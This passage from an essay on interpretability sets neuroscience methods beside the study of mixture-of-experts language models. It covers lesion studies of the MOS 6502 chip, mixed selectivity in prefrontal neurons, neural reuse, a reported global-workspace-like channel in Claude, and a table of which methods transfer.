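Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip, reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated starting up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's three behaviours.

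The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and some of these transistors affected only one.

If disabling one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two form a perfect double dissociation. The simulation contains no randomness, so neither transistor is a chance outlier, and the results cross over as Bullinaria requires. Yet the chip has no parts for particular games. Its transistors belong to circuits that perform simple operations such as adding two numbers. If only *Donkey Kong* uses a certain instruction while starting up, a transistor needed for that instruction will appear to be specific to *Donkey Kong*.

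Researchers can easily make the same mistake with experts. Suppose an expert closes brackets, and a researcher removes it and tests the model on computer code, French and medicine. Only performance on code drops, so the expert looks like a code module. A test on LaTeX, which also uses brackets, would show that the label was wrong.

The transistors' activity was misleading too. How often some of them switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. They suggest that the rates varied with the stage of the game. Other methods correctly identified features of the chip, such as its clock signal and the influence of its registers on the accumulator (where it keeps results), but these findings didn't explain how the chip computes.

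One can object that a single transistor is too small a part. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they deny that this would amount to understanding. An expert might be closer in scale to an adder than to a transistor, but its boundaries may not match those of an operation. Jonas and Kording also say that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can come much closer to this with language models, for example by using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

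They also warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain, which has far more redundancy. In a redundant system, lesioning a part that matters may not reveal its importance, as with masked experts.

Their most useful recommendation is to check methods on systems with known answers. Researchers have checked parameter decomposition this way on toy networks. Tests of experts could be checked on a model such as MiCRo, whose experts have deliberately assigned roles. A test that can't identify MiCRo's logic expert would be unlikely to identify a less distinct one in an ordinary MoE.

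### Neurons that mix variables

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for following rules and keeping things in mind, respond to mixtures of variables. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It complicates the comparison because people who compare models with the brain also tend to assume that the brain is the more neatly organized of the two. Mixed selectivity is linear if a neuron's response to a combination of variables is the sum of its responses to each one, and non-linear otherwise.

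Non-linear mixing can be useful. Suppose that $a$ is 1 in one task and 0 in another, and $b$ is 1 for one object and 0 for another. A downstream neuron should fire when exactly one of them is 1. If it can only add weighted inputs and compare the total with a positive threshold $\theta$, then the weights for $a$ and $b$ must each exceed $\theta$. But when both inputs are 1, the total is more than $2\theta$ and the neuron fires when it shouldn't. A third input that is active only for the combination, $ab$, solves the problem, because the neuron can fire when

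$$a + b - 2ab > 0.5$$

In one experiment, two monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and then had to recognise the sequence or reproduce it with eye movements. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions. Many of the 237 prefrontal neurons analysed had non-linear mixed selectivity. One, for example, responded mostly to two particular second objects, but only in the reproduction task and only after one particular first object.

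The researchers then counted the ways a simple readout could learn to divide the 24 conditions into two classes. For large populations, which they simulated by resampling the recorded neurons, the number approached the maximum of $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. For artificial neurons that each encoded one variable, it was below $2^8 = 256$. The number fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the reproduction task, although the objects could still be read from the neurons' activity. This links mixed selectivity to correct behaviour, but it doesn't show that a loss of mixed selectivity caused the errors. Mixed selectivity may also be less common than this experiment suggests. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, a later study of two brain areas in monkeys, reports only limited non-linear selectivity in both.

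A mixed-selective neuron resembles a polysemantic one, since neither has a simple label, but the usual explanations for the two are almost opposite. Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by superposition, which helps when dimensions are scarce and features rarely occur together. In the monkey experiment, dimensions were not scarce, since hundreds of neurons encoded three variables, and all three were present in every trial. Non-linear mixing increased the number of dimensions in use.

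Non-linear mixed selectivity and polysemanticity don't always occur in the same neuron. A neuron that fires only for "bank" in a text about rivers has non-linear mixed selectivity for word and context, but it is monosemantic because it responds only to riverbanks. If a neuron instead adds a response to bruises and a response to diodes, it is polysemantic, but its selectivity could be linear. Labelling the inputs that activate a neuron most can't always distinguish these cases. A researcher has to vary the two properties separately and together, and check whether their effects on the neuron's response are additive.

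### Regions with more than one use

Whole brain regions can also serve many purposes. Anderson, in *Neural reuse* (2010), argues that evolution and development often give an existing circuit new uses without ending its old ones. In his review of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language and mathematics, a typical region was active in nine of the domains. He distinguishes a circuit's "working", the basic operation it performs, from its uses, the larger tasks that operation contributes to.

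However, a count of domains is weak evidence against specialisation. *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2012) reports a related analysis of 78 brain regions, each active in 95 tasks on average. Suppose 80% of a region's 95 tasks involved language, and the other 19 fell at random into ten other domains. The region would still be active in between nine and ten of the eleven domains on average. The paper's diversity score is more informative because it also measures how evenly the tasks are spread. The score is 0 if all the tasks are in one domain and 1 if every domain has an equal share. It averaged 0.70 for the 78 regions and 0.52 when the brain was divided into much smaller ones.

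They also compared the networks of regions that tend to be active together in each domain. They measured overlap as twice the number of shared items divided by the total in both networks. The average overlap was 0.60 for regions, compared with 0.50 in random networks, and 0.09 for connections, compared with 0.14. Different domains therefore share more regions than expected by chance, but fewer connections between regions. A model could have the same organisation if different tasks used many of the same experts in different combinations.

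These analyses combine results from many people, so two neighbouring areas with separate functions can look like one area with two functions. Functional localizers avoid this problem, and they find areas specific to language. Also, even a small region contains many neurons, and different tasks may use different ones.

Other researchers question how much follows from reuse. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a published comment on Anderson's article, argues that it is safer to treat the examples as separate phenomena that happen to converge than as instances of a fundamental principle. Stanley and De Brigard (2016) argue that reuse is compatible with modules if a module is a group of cooperating regions, identifiable by network analysis, and one region can belong to several groups.

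An expert that works in many subjects may be polysemantic, or it may perform one operation that has many uses. For example, an expert that closes brackets in both LaTeX and computer code performs one operation, while an expert that responds to bruises and diodes might perform two. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could use examples from one subject to find a direction in the expert's output that controls the behaviour, then check whether changing that direction has the same effect in another subject. Strengthening experts for English mathematics improved answers in other languages, which is consistent with reuse, but those experiments didn't identify a common operation.

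One of Anderson's arguments doesn't carry over to models. He reports that language activates more widely scattered brain regions than vision or attention does. Long connections use more resources, so if any circuit could learn any job, he would expect the brain to keep the parts of each function close together. He infers that local circuits have fairly fixed workings, and that language has to use them wherever they are. An ordinary MoE has no penalty for distance between experts, so finding the experts for a task scattered across a layer wouldn't be evidence of how flexible they are.

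### The channel that parts share

Specialised parts also need a way to exchange results. In global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of long-range connections makes it available to many specialised processes in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude. In a band of middle layers, they identify representations that the model is ready to put into words, and call these the J-space. For example, Claude can use a representation of "France" in the J-space to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Anthropic says, Claude still interacted normally but lost "its higher-order cognitive functions". If models depend on such a channel, removing an expert could ruin reasoning that happens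 elsewhere, because the expert's result no longer reaches the channel.

This similarity is functional. The method selects representations that the model is ready to verbalise, which partly guarantees that the model can report them but not that it uses them in silent reasoning. Losing complex reasoning while keeping grammar is only a single dissociation. The brain theory relies on regions that excite each other in loops, whereas a transformer passes each token's vector through its layers once. Anthropic published invited outside commentaries with the paper. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), is by two developers of the brain theory, whose questions led Anthropic to change its report while preparing it. Evidence that a model's channel does some of the same jobs as the brain's wouldn't be enough to answer the question in their title.

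### What transfers

The methods of neuroscience transfer to models better than its conclusions do:

| What might transfer | How far | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental designs, such as localizers and double dissociations | Mostly, with changes for routing | The language localizer found units that dense models need, and masking Arabic experts in Command A+ mainly harmed Arabic. | Localizers for mathematics and theory of mind often failed. In Jonas and Kording's chip, lesions suggested parts for particular games that don't exist. |
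| Statistical controls, such as random lesions and separate test data | Fully, and models allow many more of them | Malharin and colleagues could compare 100 damaged networks, and Juola and Plunkett show why extreme cases mislead. | Controls don't correct a wrong description of what a part does. |
| Hypotheses about function, such as a split between language and reasoning | As ideas to test | Neurons in six dense models grouped by domains based on brain networks. | Shared answer formats may explain part of the grouping. Anderson's review suggests that many brain regions serve several domains. |
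| Claims about shared mechanism | Not established | Models can predict brain activity, and the J-space has some functions of a global workspace. | Predictions were almost equally good with and without a brain-like layout. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, modules arose from a wiring cost that ordinary models don't pay. |
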